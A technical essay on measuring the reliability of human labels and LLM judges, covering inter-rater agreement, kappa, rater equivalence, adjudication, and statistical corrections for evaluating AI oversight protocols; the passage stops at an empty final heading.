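The claim that model judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other goes back mainly to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). People read two models' answers to a question and voted for the better one or for a tie, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with a voter 85% of the time, and two voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Both comparisons are fair in form because they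 compare GPT-4 and the second voter with the same kind of target, one person's vote.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges from nine companies on the MT-Bench votes. The judges' exact match, the share of items on which the verdict equals the human label, ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Exact match was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa subtracts.

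Chance agreement can explain only part of that gap. They put it at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts, and at that rate an exact match of 80% to 85% would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, because their exact match leaves out items that the human called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. The best judge's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all items, compared with 85% when ties are left out. Ties would then account for about half of that judge's 34-point gap. The 67% is also almost the same as GPT-4's agreement in 2023.

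A kappa of 0.5 is about what human experts reach with each other on these questions. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts who rated 120 MT-Bench items agreed on 66% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. The newer judges are therefore close to human agreement by either measure, though a perfect judge would reach a kappa of about 0.70 if the experts' errors were independent.

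A judge's agreement with itself is weak evidence of its quality. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same items again, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of the harder JudgeBench items.

### When people barely agree

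In one astronomy project, the human annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had AI systems and simple programs propose research questions from papers published before a cutoff date. A judge then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

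To validate the judge, two human annotators and five models labelled 90 questions. The humans gave the same label to about two in five questions, for a kappa of 0.17. The models' kappas with one of the annotators, a professional team, ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so by the usual reasoning every model matched human agreement.

That baseline is weak. The other annotator was not an expert and was the first author of one of the submissions being tested, although he did not know which system had produced each question. His agreement with everyone else was low, and he marked only 9 questions as ignored, while the team marked 24. With 90 items, each of these kappas is also uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so the data cannot show whether any model agreed with the team better than he did.

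Even if the baseline is right, the models probably scored far below what a perfect judge would. If the two annotators were equally accurate, made independent errors and used the four labels equally often, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.41 with each of them, the square root of the 0.17 between them. If the professional team was the more accurate of the two, a perfect judge would agree with it even more.

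The models agreed with each other much better than they agreed with people. The two newest, from different companies, gave the same label on 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Mao points out that a judge would have looked about three times as reliable if it had been validated against another model instead of against people. Some of the agreement between models was also uninformative. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, but they almost never used the label "answered", which left them fewer labels to disagree about.

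Mao also tested the judge without human labels, by giving it abstracts retrieved for a different question. The share of questions it considered at least partly addressed or posed fell from 74% to 20%. The judge was therefore responding to the evidence, but 20% is still high, since the mismatched abstracts should rarely have had any connection to the question. When neutral codes replaced the label names and the definitions stayed the same, the judge's kappa with its own earlier verdicts was only 0.57. The definitions were evidently loose enough for the names to influence the verdict, and that looseness may also be why the human raters disagreed.

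### When people agree well

People agree much more when they have a specific outcome to check. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that involve images and software tools, such as reading an event poster and adding the event to a calendar. Three experts decided whether the agent had succeeded in each of 100 recorded attempts, using the same instructions, completion criteria and record of database changes as the model judges. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of attempts, with a mean kappa of 0.782.

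The chosen judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the experts' majority label on 86% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.709. This is close to the experts' agreement with each other, though a majority label is easier to match than a single expert's. If the experts' errors were independent, each expert was right about 94% of the time and their majority about 99%. A fourth, equally accurate expert would then match the majority on about 93% of attempts, seven percentage points more than the judge.

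A second model, Qwen 3.5-397B, scored slightly higher than the chosen judge, but its errors were very different:

| Judge | Agreement with majority | Kappa | Failures it passed (of 56) | Successes it failed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 10 | 3 |

Ma and colleagues preferred Sonnet to the other proprietary models they considered partly because it rarely passes a failed attempt. As a result, it underestimates success, passing 34% of the attempts when the experts passed 44%. This gap is not visible in the agreement figures, which differ by only one attempt in a hundred. The underestimate seems to matter little for ranking agents here, since the rankings hardly changed when the researchers used judges from other companies. In an oversight experiment, a judge that rejects too many answers could still favour whichever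 protocol produces more wrong ones.

### Doctors and other professionals

Professional training does not guarantee high agreement between raters. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), doctors and a model grader, GPT-4.1, judged whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The paper scored each doctor against the other doctors and scored the grader the same way. The grader scored above the average doctor on five of the seven themes.

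In the verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, two doctors agreed only 77.5% of the time. If the doctors' errors were independent, a perfect grader would agree with a doctor about 87% of the time, so a grader that agreed with doctors as often as they agree with each other could still improve its agreement rate by almost ten percentage points.

*GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, covers work products such as reports and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI's experimental automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are ignored and errors are independent, these rates imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. The gap in accuracy would then be larger than the five-point gap in agreement.

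### The reference depends on who labels

Agreement studies usually report "human agreement" as if any group of raters would give the same result. Jha (2026) tested this assumption in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts had rated each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the items, so Jha looked mainly at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too.

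Even on these relatively clear items, experts and crowd workers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a similar analysis of 246 MT-Bench items, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5%. But in both collections, the six models ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels.

Jha shows that the rankings were stable partly by luck. Changing the group of raters shifted the gap between two models' win rates, and the shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. The chance that at least one of the six models would change rank was 28%, and it would be 86% for ten models spread over the same range.

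The same estimate roughly indicates how often a change of raters would reverse a comparison between two oversight protocols. In the running example, protocol A's measured lead is 4.2 points with one rater per question. If changing raters affected the protocols as much as it affected these models, it would reverse that lead about 5% of the time and a one-point lead about 35% of the time. The estimate comes from only six models, and changing raters could have a much larger effect on a protocol that specifically helps with questions that crowd workers get wrong.

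The choice of raters also changes how good a judge looks. Jha tested three model judges on MultiPref, and all agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9%. Jha first suspected label noise but withdrew this explanation, because noise would have produced a larger gap for more consistent judges and he found a smaller one. The gap may instead arise because companies trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but he could not test this.

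Some details of the set-up mattered more than the choice of raters. When Jha changed only the output format for one model judge, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts on just 47.2% of 500 items. An agreement figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and output format, not to the model in general.

A gap between groups of raters does not show which one is right. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked 599 crowd workers whether messages written by AI agents leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant. The researchers also labelled 60 of the messages themselves and treated their own labels as correct. The table gives kappas with those labels. The figures for models are averages over four judges:

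| | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Models shown no human labels | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Models shown crowd labels for a different reply to the same request | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Models also shown crowd labels for the message itself | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The authors' labels for leaks are hard to defend as the truth. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what counts as a privacy violation. If so, a majority of ordinary people may be a better reference than a few researchers, and a kappa of 0.62 measures how far the researchers differ from the public. Omissions are closer to a matter of fact than leaks are. The crowd is the weaker reference for omissions because the workers could not see the files and messages the agent had read, so they judged mostly by comparing two replies.

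The last row shows how a model can appear to beat people by using their labels. The judges agreed with the authors on omissions more closely than the crowd majority did, but only after reading what the crowd had written about the same message. The researchers consider the row above the more realistic test. With 60 messages, differences of 0.1 in kappa could be due to chance.

Shared information also makes models agree more with each other. On a separate set of messages, the average kappa between two judges for leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after they read the same crowd labels. Some of that gain could come from greater accuracy and some from deference to the labels, but agreement between the judges doesn't show how much comes from each.

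### Three tests of "as good as a human"

Researchers have proposed stricter ways to decide whether a model can stand in for a rater. The alternative annotator test, by Calderon and colleagues, needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It excludes one rater at a time and counts, for each item, how many of the remaining raters' labels match the model's and how many match the excluded rater's. The model or the excluded rater wins the item by having more matches, and a tie counts as a win for both.

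The model beats a rater if its share of wins is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests. In trials with six models on ten datasets, proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and some passed on most of the datasets.

The allowance has a large effect. Suppose three raters in the running example label each question and everyone's errors are independent. The model's share of wins minus the rater's share is then (p − q)(2q − 1), where p is the model's accuracy and q the rater's. With an allowance of 10 percentage points and enough questions, any model that is right more than about 71% of the time would pass, even though the raters are right 85% of the time. With an allowance of 20 points, 57% would be enough. The judges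 under protocols A and B would both pass with either allowance, so passing does not show that a judge is as accurate as the raters or which protocol is better.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues (2025) use a z-score to compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. They first keep only models whose scores correlate strongly with human scores. They then take each model's kappa with people, subtract the average kappa between people, and divide by the standard deviation of the kappas between people. A model within one standard deviation of the human average is "human-like", and a model more than one standard deviation above it is "super-consistent". Of 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

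This test uses the spread of kappas between people as its unit of measurement, which is doubtful with few raters. The three pairs of experts in the study by Ma and colleagues had kappas between 0.772 and 0.798, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A model with a kappa of 0.75 would be more than two standard deviations below the average. But with only 100 items, sampling error alone could move any of these kappas by about 0.12. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a super-consistent model may be more reliable than people or may be oversimplifying the task.

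Rater equivalence expresses a judge's quality as a number of human raters. Resnick, Kong and colleagues proposed it in 2021 under the name "survey equivalence". They score the judge against one rater at a time, and score panels of other raters against that same rater. The judge's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores as well as the judge. This avoids comparing how well a model agrees with a majority to how well individual raters agree with each other. The method requires enough raters per item to form the panels.

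In the running example, one rater matches another on 74.5% of questions, a majority of three matches a further rater on 80.7%, and a majority of five on 83.1%. The next table applies all three measures to judges of different accuracy, assuming independent errors:

| Judge's true accuracy | Share of wins minus the rater's | Kappa with one rater (two raters: 0.49) | Matches with one rater | Rater equivalence |
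|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (protocol B) | −4.9 points | 0.39 | 69.6% | less than one |
| 84% (protocol A) | −0.7 | 0.48 | 73.8% | just under one |
| 95% | +7.0 | 0.63 | 81.5% | between three and five |
| 100% | +10.5 | 0.70 | 85.0% | more than any panel |

All three measures rank the judges correctly here because errors are independent. None of them can detect shared errors, since each uses other raters' answers in place of the truth. If all the raters were wrong in the same way on the same 15% of questions, they would agree on everything. A perfect judge would match them on only 85% of questions, lose to every rater in the alternative annotator test unless the allowance covered the difference, and be scored as worth less than one rater.

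### What matching human agreement shows

Suppose a judge in the running example agrees with a rater on 74.5% of questions, as often as a second rater would. The judge's accuracy still depends on how many of the rater's mistakes it repeats. If its errors are independent of the rater's, it is right 85% of the time, like the rater. If it repeats all of the rater's mistakes, it is right only 59.5% of the time, and if it repeats none, 89.5%.

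Nor does matching human agreement mean that a judge has reached the ceiling, which is 10.5 points higher in this example.

In the original MT-Bench result, human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time and with GPT-4 85% of the time. If errors were independent, each voter would have been right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94% of the time. A model from 2023 would then have been clearly more accurate than the people whose votes were used to judge it. GPT-4 may instead have shared some of the voters' preferences, such as for longer or better-formatted answers, which would raise its agreement with them without making it more accurate.

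Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdicts of their 21 judges, which seems to be evidence against a shared preference for length. But Chen and colleagues predicted two thirds of the human votes from surface features, including length, and the newer judges match most of those votes. Either most of the predictive power came from the other features, or the measure of length bias missed some of the effect of length.

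A judge can also improve in ways that the labels do not register. Norman and colleagues report the kappas of three OpenAI models released between 2024 and 2026, both on MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences, and on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

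An experimenter with only the MT-Bench votes would have concluded that two years of development had not improved these models as judges. Across all 21 judges, kappas spanned 60 points on JudgeBench but less than 14 on MT-Bench.

Random errors in the votes cannot fully explain this compression. With two balanced answers, they would have to shrink every kappa to about 22% of its true value to turn a 60-point range into a 14-point one. No judge could then score above 0.22, but the best reached 0.51. More likely, the two tests measure different abilities. Many MT-Bench questions ask for writing or advice, and being able to spot a subtle error in a proof does little to help a judge predict which of two essays a reader will prefer.

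## Methods for estimating, raising and correcting for the limit

An experimenter can find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from slips by asking a rater to relabel an item once they have had time to forget their first answer.

### Asking the same rater twice

In the running example, two raters disagree on 25.5% of questions. If all their mistakes are random slips, a rater who answers every question twice will also contradict themselves on 25.5% of them. If all their mistakes come from settled false beliefs, the rater will never contradict themselves, despite being wrong on 15% of the questions. Asking each question twice therefore helps separate random slips from settled beliefs, but it can't show who is right when two raters stick to different answers.

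Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, studied webcam pictures of Mount Fuji. One of the researchers sorted 2,010 pictures into four classes, from a perfect view to a hidden mountain, and these labels became the reference. Three months later, the same researcher relabelled 232 of the pictures and changed 54% of the labels. Student volunteers who labelled pictures from the reference set matched the reference labels 49% of the time, about as often as the researcher's own second labels did (46%).

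The labelling scheme may account for some of the changes. The first round had no class for unusable pictures, and only 161 of the 232 pictures received a visibility class both times. If the other 71 all count as changes, they make up more than half of the total, and the person changed only about a third of the remaining labels. Most of those changes were small. Of the 161 pictures, 94% stayed within one class of their first label, and 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good and poor views. If a severity scale shows the same pattern, an experimenter could ask judges for a coarser verdict, since the labels are more consistent at that level.

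Some of the disagreement looks like a steady difference in threshold between the students and the researcher, rather than wavering. When the reference label was "cloudy", the students answered "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. Every student who had labelled more than thirty reference pictures showed the same confusion.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated labels to remove slips from a test while keeping real differences of opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they labelled the item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that any one label differs from the primary label. On a two-way question, a rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two labels differs from it, so

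self-disagreement = 2f(1 − f)

and therefore

f = (1 − √(1 − 2 × self-disagreement)) / 2

Few datasets have enough repeated labels to calculate f for every rater and item, so Gordon and colleagues group items on which raters were similarly divided. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments that raters marked as toxic or not. In the group that includes comments with six "toxic" votes out of ten, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 17.7%.

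Slips pull a split vote towards 50–50. If a share v of raters have "toxic" as their primary label and each rater slips with probability f, the share who answer "toxic" on one occasion is v(1 − f) + (1 − v)f. Setting this share to 60% and solving for v gives a true split of about 65 to 35. The paper prints 54% and 28%, which do not follow from its formula, though their ratio is close to that of 65 to 35.

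The researchers then score a classifier against each rater's estimated primary label instead of one majority label. They tried this on an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer, which would have a perfect score against an ordinary answer key:

| Task | Score against raw individual labels | Score after removing slips |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
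| Adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Slips explain much of the disagreement about credibility but almost none of the disagreement about adult content. A real toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against primary labels, about the same as the imaginary classifier's. A classifier that ranked comments by how many people object to them would have a higher AUC than the imaginary one, which answers only yes or no. Gordon and colleagues' claim that no classifier could beat the imaginary one's scores is therefore too strong for AUC.

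The estimates also depend on how the researchers obtain f. Three of the five datasets had no repeated labels, so they trained a model to predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters and used its error rate as f. On the toxicity data, where both methods were possible, using the model instead of repeated labels raised the imaginary classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.81.

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times, taking each rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. Starting from one label per rater, the deconvolution closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy against those primary labels. The method also measures how many people would agree with a decision, so on a factual question it would count a rater's firm false belief as one of the right answers.

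### Model judges contradict themselves too

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs was 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source, and 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench. The most consistent model, Qwen 3 32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time. Norman and colleagues found near-perfect consistency in a smaller Qwen 3 model, so self-agreement evidently depends on both the model and how the experimenter runs it.

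Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat its answer every time, but it did not make the verdicts on summaries more accurate. Taking the majority of three runs did:

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. The gains are small because the judges repeated most of their errors from run to run. If Qwen 3's errors had been independent between runs, its majority verdict would have reached about 89%. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not measure how consistent people are on these tasks, and they recommend that researchers who collect human ratings measure this.

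### Inferring which raters to trust

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. They applied this method to patient records, in which several observers had noted the same facts.

The method alternates between two steps, described in the software documentation of the crowdsourcing company Toloka. One step uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct for each item. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. In the full model, a rater's error rate can depend on the true answer. A simpler version, which shortens the arithmetic, assumes that there are two equally common answers and that each rater is equally accurate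 on both.

Three raters label 100 questions. They all agree on 60, rater 1 differs from the other two on five, rater 2 on ten and rater 3 on 25. The calculation can start by treating the majority as correct, which makes the raters 95%, 90% and 75% accurate. These accuracies then give the probability that the majority is right on each of the five questions where rater 1 differs from the other two. The probability that rater 1 is wrong and the others are right is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.034. The probability that rater 1 is right and the others are wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.024. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.024), or 59%.

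The same calculation gives an 86% probability that the majority is right when rater 2 stands alone, 98% when rater 3 does and almost 100% when all three agree. We then re-estimate rater 1's accuracy by adding up the probabilities that rater 1 was right on each question. The sum is 59.9 for the unanimous questions, 2.1 for the five on which rater 1 stood alone, 8.6 for the ten on which rater 2 did and 24.6 for the 25 on which rater 3 did, which gives an estimated accuracy of 95.2%. The estimates for raters 2 and 3 fall to 88.8% and 71.9%.

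Repeating the two steps until the estimates stop changing gives accuracies of 98.3%, 86.2% and 70.7%. By these estimates, rater 1 is right with probability 79% when the other two raters both disagree, so the best label for those five questions is rater 1's. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in their abstract, referring to finding the best-fitting error rates, not the truth.

Shared errors can make the result badly wrong, because the method treats raters' errors as independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose rater 1 is right on 90% of questions, while raters 2 and 3 always give the same answer and are right on 80%. The best-fitting accuracy estimates are 100% for raters 2 and 3 and 74% for rater 1. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 26 of 100 questions and is right on 18 of those, but the method would choose the wrong answer on all 18. Adding several similar language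 models to a panel of human raters could cause the same problem, since the models would make many of the same mistakes.

### Adjudication and clearer standards

Adjudication requires extra work only on the questions that raters dispute. In the running example, if an ordinary rater settles the disputes between two others, the labels are 93.9% accurate, the same as with a majority vote of three raters. If a senior expert who is right 95% of the time settles them instead, accuracy rises to 96.5%.

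Even with a perfect adjudicator, the labels could be only 97.75% accurate, because the adjudicator never sees the 2.25% of questions that both raters get wrong. In the earlier example, where both raters get the same ten misleading questions wrong and each makes five separate mistakes, perfect adjudication gives only 90%. An experimenter can find some of the shared errors by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of undisputed questions.

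Clearer instructions can prevent disagreements between raters. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, writes standards for judging AI answers about the news. The company interviews senior experts about how they would assess real answers, then drafts rules from what they say. Other experts apply the rules independently. If their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.67, senior experts look for ambiguities and revise the rules.

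On new test items, pairs of experts reached an alpha of 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.69 for whether the source was state-controlled, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned. The last figure is below the company's threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues do not report alphas for the experts before they had the rules, so the results don't show how much the rules helped. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement.

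Rules can also raise agreement by changing what raters are asked to judge. One of Forum AI's rules counts an answer as neutral if it argues for one side at the user's request. Experts who apply this rule will agree about such answers, whether or not they would have called them neutral without it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, that another panel might have produced different standards, and that a single adjudicated label hides real ambiguity.

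A judge that follows the same rules as the raters will match them more often. In the same study, a model judge built on the experts' standards agreed with the experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79. Two judges whose rubrics AI coding agents wrote from a minimal description reached 0.03 and 0.30. But the experts' standards define what counts as a bad source, so the comparison mainly shows that judges built without those standards are unlikely to arrive at the same definition.

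### Dropping disputed items

The easiest way to make an answer key more reliable is to keep only the items on which raters agree. Michael et al. and Khan et al. did this with QuALITY questions before running their debates. The method works well if all questions are equally hard. But raters are more likely to disagree on hard questions, so it tends to remove the ones on which a good oversight protocol may help most.

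Suppose that four fifths of the questions in the running example are easy, and that the judge is right on 90% of them under either protocol. On the hard fifth, the judge is right 60% of the time under A and 30% under B. The overall accuracies are still 84% and 78%, but A's whole lead comes from the hard questions. Raters are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, which averages 85%. If judges and raters err independently within each group, these are the results:

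| Questions kept | Share kept | Label accuracy | True gap on kept questions | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with one label each | 100% | 85% | 6.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Two raters agree | 76.5% | 95.8% | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Three raters agree | 64.8% | 98.6% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Five raters agree | 49.7% | 99.8% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Keeping only the questions that all five raters agree on makes the labels almost perfect, but it also makes the test easier. On those questions, the judges' true accuracies are 88.5% and 87.1%, and most of the difference between the protocols disappears. An experimenter with five labels per question would do better to keep every question and use the majority label, which gives a measured gap of 3.2 points. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering for a similar reason, since a deployed system will still have to handle disputed cases.

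### Correcting the score

An experimenter who knows how accurate the labels are can leave them alone and correct the score. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. The standard correction is Rogan and Gladen's, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For a judge on two-way questions, it amounts to solving the formula for measured accuracy for p:

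p = (M + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If a judge scores 82% and q is 0.85, the corrected accuracy is 0.67 / 0.70, or 95.7%. In the running example, the same formula converts the measured 73.8% and 69.6% back to 84% and 78%.

Dividing by 0.70 also magnifies chance variation. On 500 questions, the 82% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, which becomes 4.8 after correction. The interval then runs from 90.9% to an impossible 100.5%. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns in its software documentation that the correction fails when the measured rate falls outside the range that the error rates allow. Here, that happens whenever a judge scores above q.

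A mistaken estimate of q can do more harm. If q is 0.90, the judge who scored 82% is right 90% of the time, and if q is 0.80, the formula gives an impossible 103%. An experimenter who checked 200 labels and found 85% correct would know q only to within about five points. Including this uncertainty as well widens the margin on the corrected 95.7% to about eight points.

An error in q matters less when comparing two protocols, because the correction only divides the measured gap between them by 2q − 1. The measured gap of 4.2 points becomes 7 points if q is 0.80, 6 if it is 0.85 and 5.3 if it is 0.90, and protocol A stays ahead in each case.

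The formula also requires the judge's errors to be independent of the raters' errors. If the judge repeated half of the raters' wrong labels, its true accuracy is the uncorrected 82%, and the correction introduces an error of almost 14 percentage points.

### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Experimenters often have a small number of labels that they trust, perhaps from specialists, and can get many more from crowd workers or a language model. Using the cheaper labels alone is risky because even fairly accurate ones can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a labeller is right on 80 of 100 questions with two possible answers. One system is right on the same 80 and ten more, and another on the same 80 and five more. The first system disagrees with the labeller on ten questions and the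 second on five, so against its labels the better system scores 90% and the worse one 95%.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if cheap and trusted labels lead to the same score on a share r of items, this agreement alone guarantees the right order of two systems only when their accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). The cheap labels could overstate one system's accuracy by 1 − r and understate the other's by as much. With r at 85%, the gap would have to exceed 30 points. Guaranteeing the right order for protocols A and B would take agreement above 97%. These thresholds assume the worst case, in which one judge repeats every wrong label and the other repeats none.

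Prediction-powered inference uses the trusted labels to measure the bias of the cheap ones. Suppose the judge under protocol A answers 5,000 questions that have only cheap labels, and its answers match 73.8% of those labels. Another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same source, have both kinds of label. On those, the judge matches 84% of the trusted labels and 74% of the cheap ones. The cheap labels therefore understate its accuracy by about ten percentage points, and adding ten points to 73.8% gives an estimate of 83.8%. The method doesn't require independent errors, because any bias from shared mistakes appears in the 200 questions too.

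The estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisier than the trusted labels alone. Its variance is

(variance of cheap scores) / N + (variance of the difference between trusted and cheap scores) / n

where N is the number of questions with only cheap labels and n the number with both. In the running example, the second variance is 0.140, while the variance of the trusted scores themselves is 0.134. Adding the cheap labels at full strength therefore makes the estimate slightly worse. A refined version gives them a weight between zero and one, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. The best weight here is a little under one half.

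The next table compares the methods for protocol A, whose true accuracy is 84%. It assumes 200 trusted labels, 5,000 cheap ones from single raters, and independent errors:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels, uncorrected | 73.8% | ±1.2 points |
| Cheap labels, corrected with the exact q | 84% | ±1.7 |
| Cheap labels, corrected with q estimated from the 200 | 84% | ±5.1 |
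| Trusted labels only | 84% | ±5.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 84% | ±4.2 |

Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using the same random samples can do better than the last row, unless the experimenter knows more about the questions or the labeller. Adding any number of cheap labels multiplies the effective number of trusted labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between a system's scores on the two kinds of label. In the example ρ² is 0.34, so 200 trusted labels combined with cheap ones are equivalent to at most about 303 trusted labels.

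Their main theorem is that if a cheap labeller is no more accurate than the system it scores, ρ² is at most one half, so cheap labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half. Suppose a system is right on 95% of two-way questions and the labeller on 90%, with independent errors. On 1,000 questions, the system makes 50 mistakes. The labeller flags 45 of them, but also flags 95 correct answers. Most of the flags are therefore errors by the labeller, so they give little information about where the system fails.

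The researchers tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench, using models as cheap labellers. The saving stayed below half except when leading models scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the labeller give probabilities instead of single answers helped, but the saving exceeded the limit only for systems clearly weaker than the labeller.

The theorem allows larger savings when the labeller makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, its labels could in principle replace up to three quarters of the trusted ones. The labeller can be more accurate in oversight experiments, where the system being scored is a judge with limited information. Khan and colleagues' model matched 92.5% of the QuALITY labels when it could read the whole story, more than any group of judges who saw only arguments and quotations. In the running example, labels from a reader that accurate would make each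 trusted label worth up to 2.4 trusted labels used alone. The saving would be smaller on questions where nobody has better information than the judge.

An experimenter who wants to measure only the gap between two protocols can also save trusted labels by collecting them just for the two-way questions on which the judges differ. In the running example, 80% power with perfect labels takes 670 questions, but about 207 of them would need trusted labels.

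### Setting bounds on the cheap labels' errors

The table shows how much it helps to know the cheap labels' error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course between treating these rates as known and ignoring them. The method estimates three quantities together: how often the system fails, how often the cheap labels flag a real failure, and how often they flag a success by mistake. It chooses the values that make all the observed labels most probable, while restricting the two rates for the cheap labels to a plausible range.

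The range comes from the trusted labels. Suppose they reveal 32 failures, and the cheap labels flagged 27 of them. The method then restricts the detection rate to between about 75% and 90%, an interval with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. More trusted labels narrow the interval. The restriction can introduce a small bias, because the true rate may lie outside the interval, but it prevents a small sample from producing extreme estimates.

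On two datasets about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than the alternatives', including prediction-powered inference. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more trusted labels. A version that groups items by the labelling model's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce.

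Shen and colleagues also consider the case where the experimenter knows the error rates exactly. In the running example, their formula then makes 200 trusted and 5,000 cheap labels worth about 1,900 trusted ones. But if the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate is biased, and adding more labels doesn't remove the bias. The rates may also differ between protocols, since a judge who shares the raters' mistakes under consultancy may not share them under debate. An experimenter should therefore estimate the rates separately for each protocol.

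### Scoring against the full spread of labels

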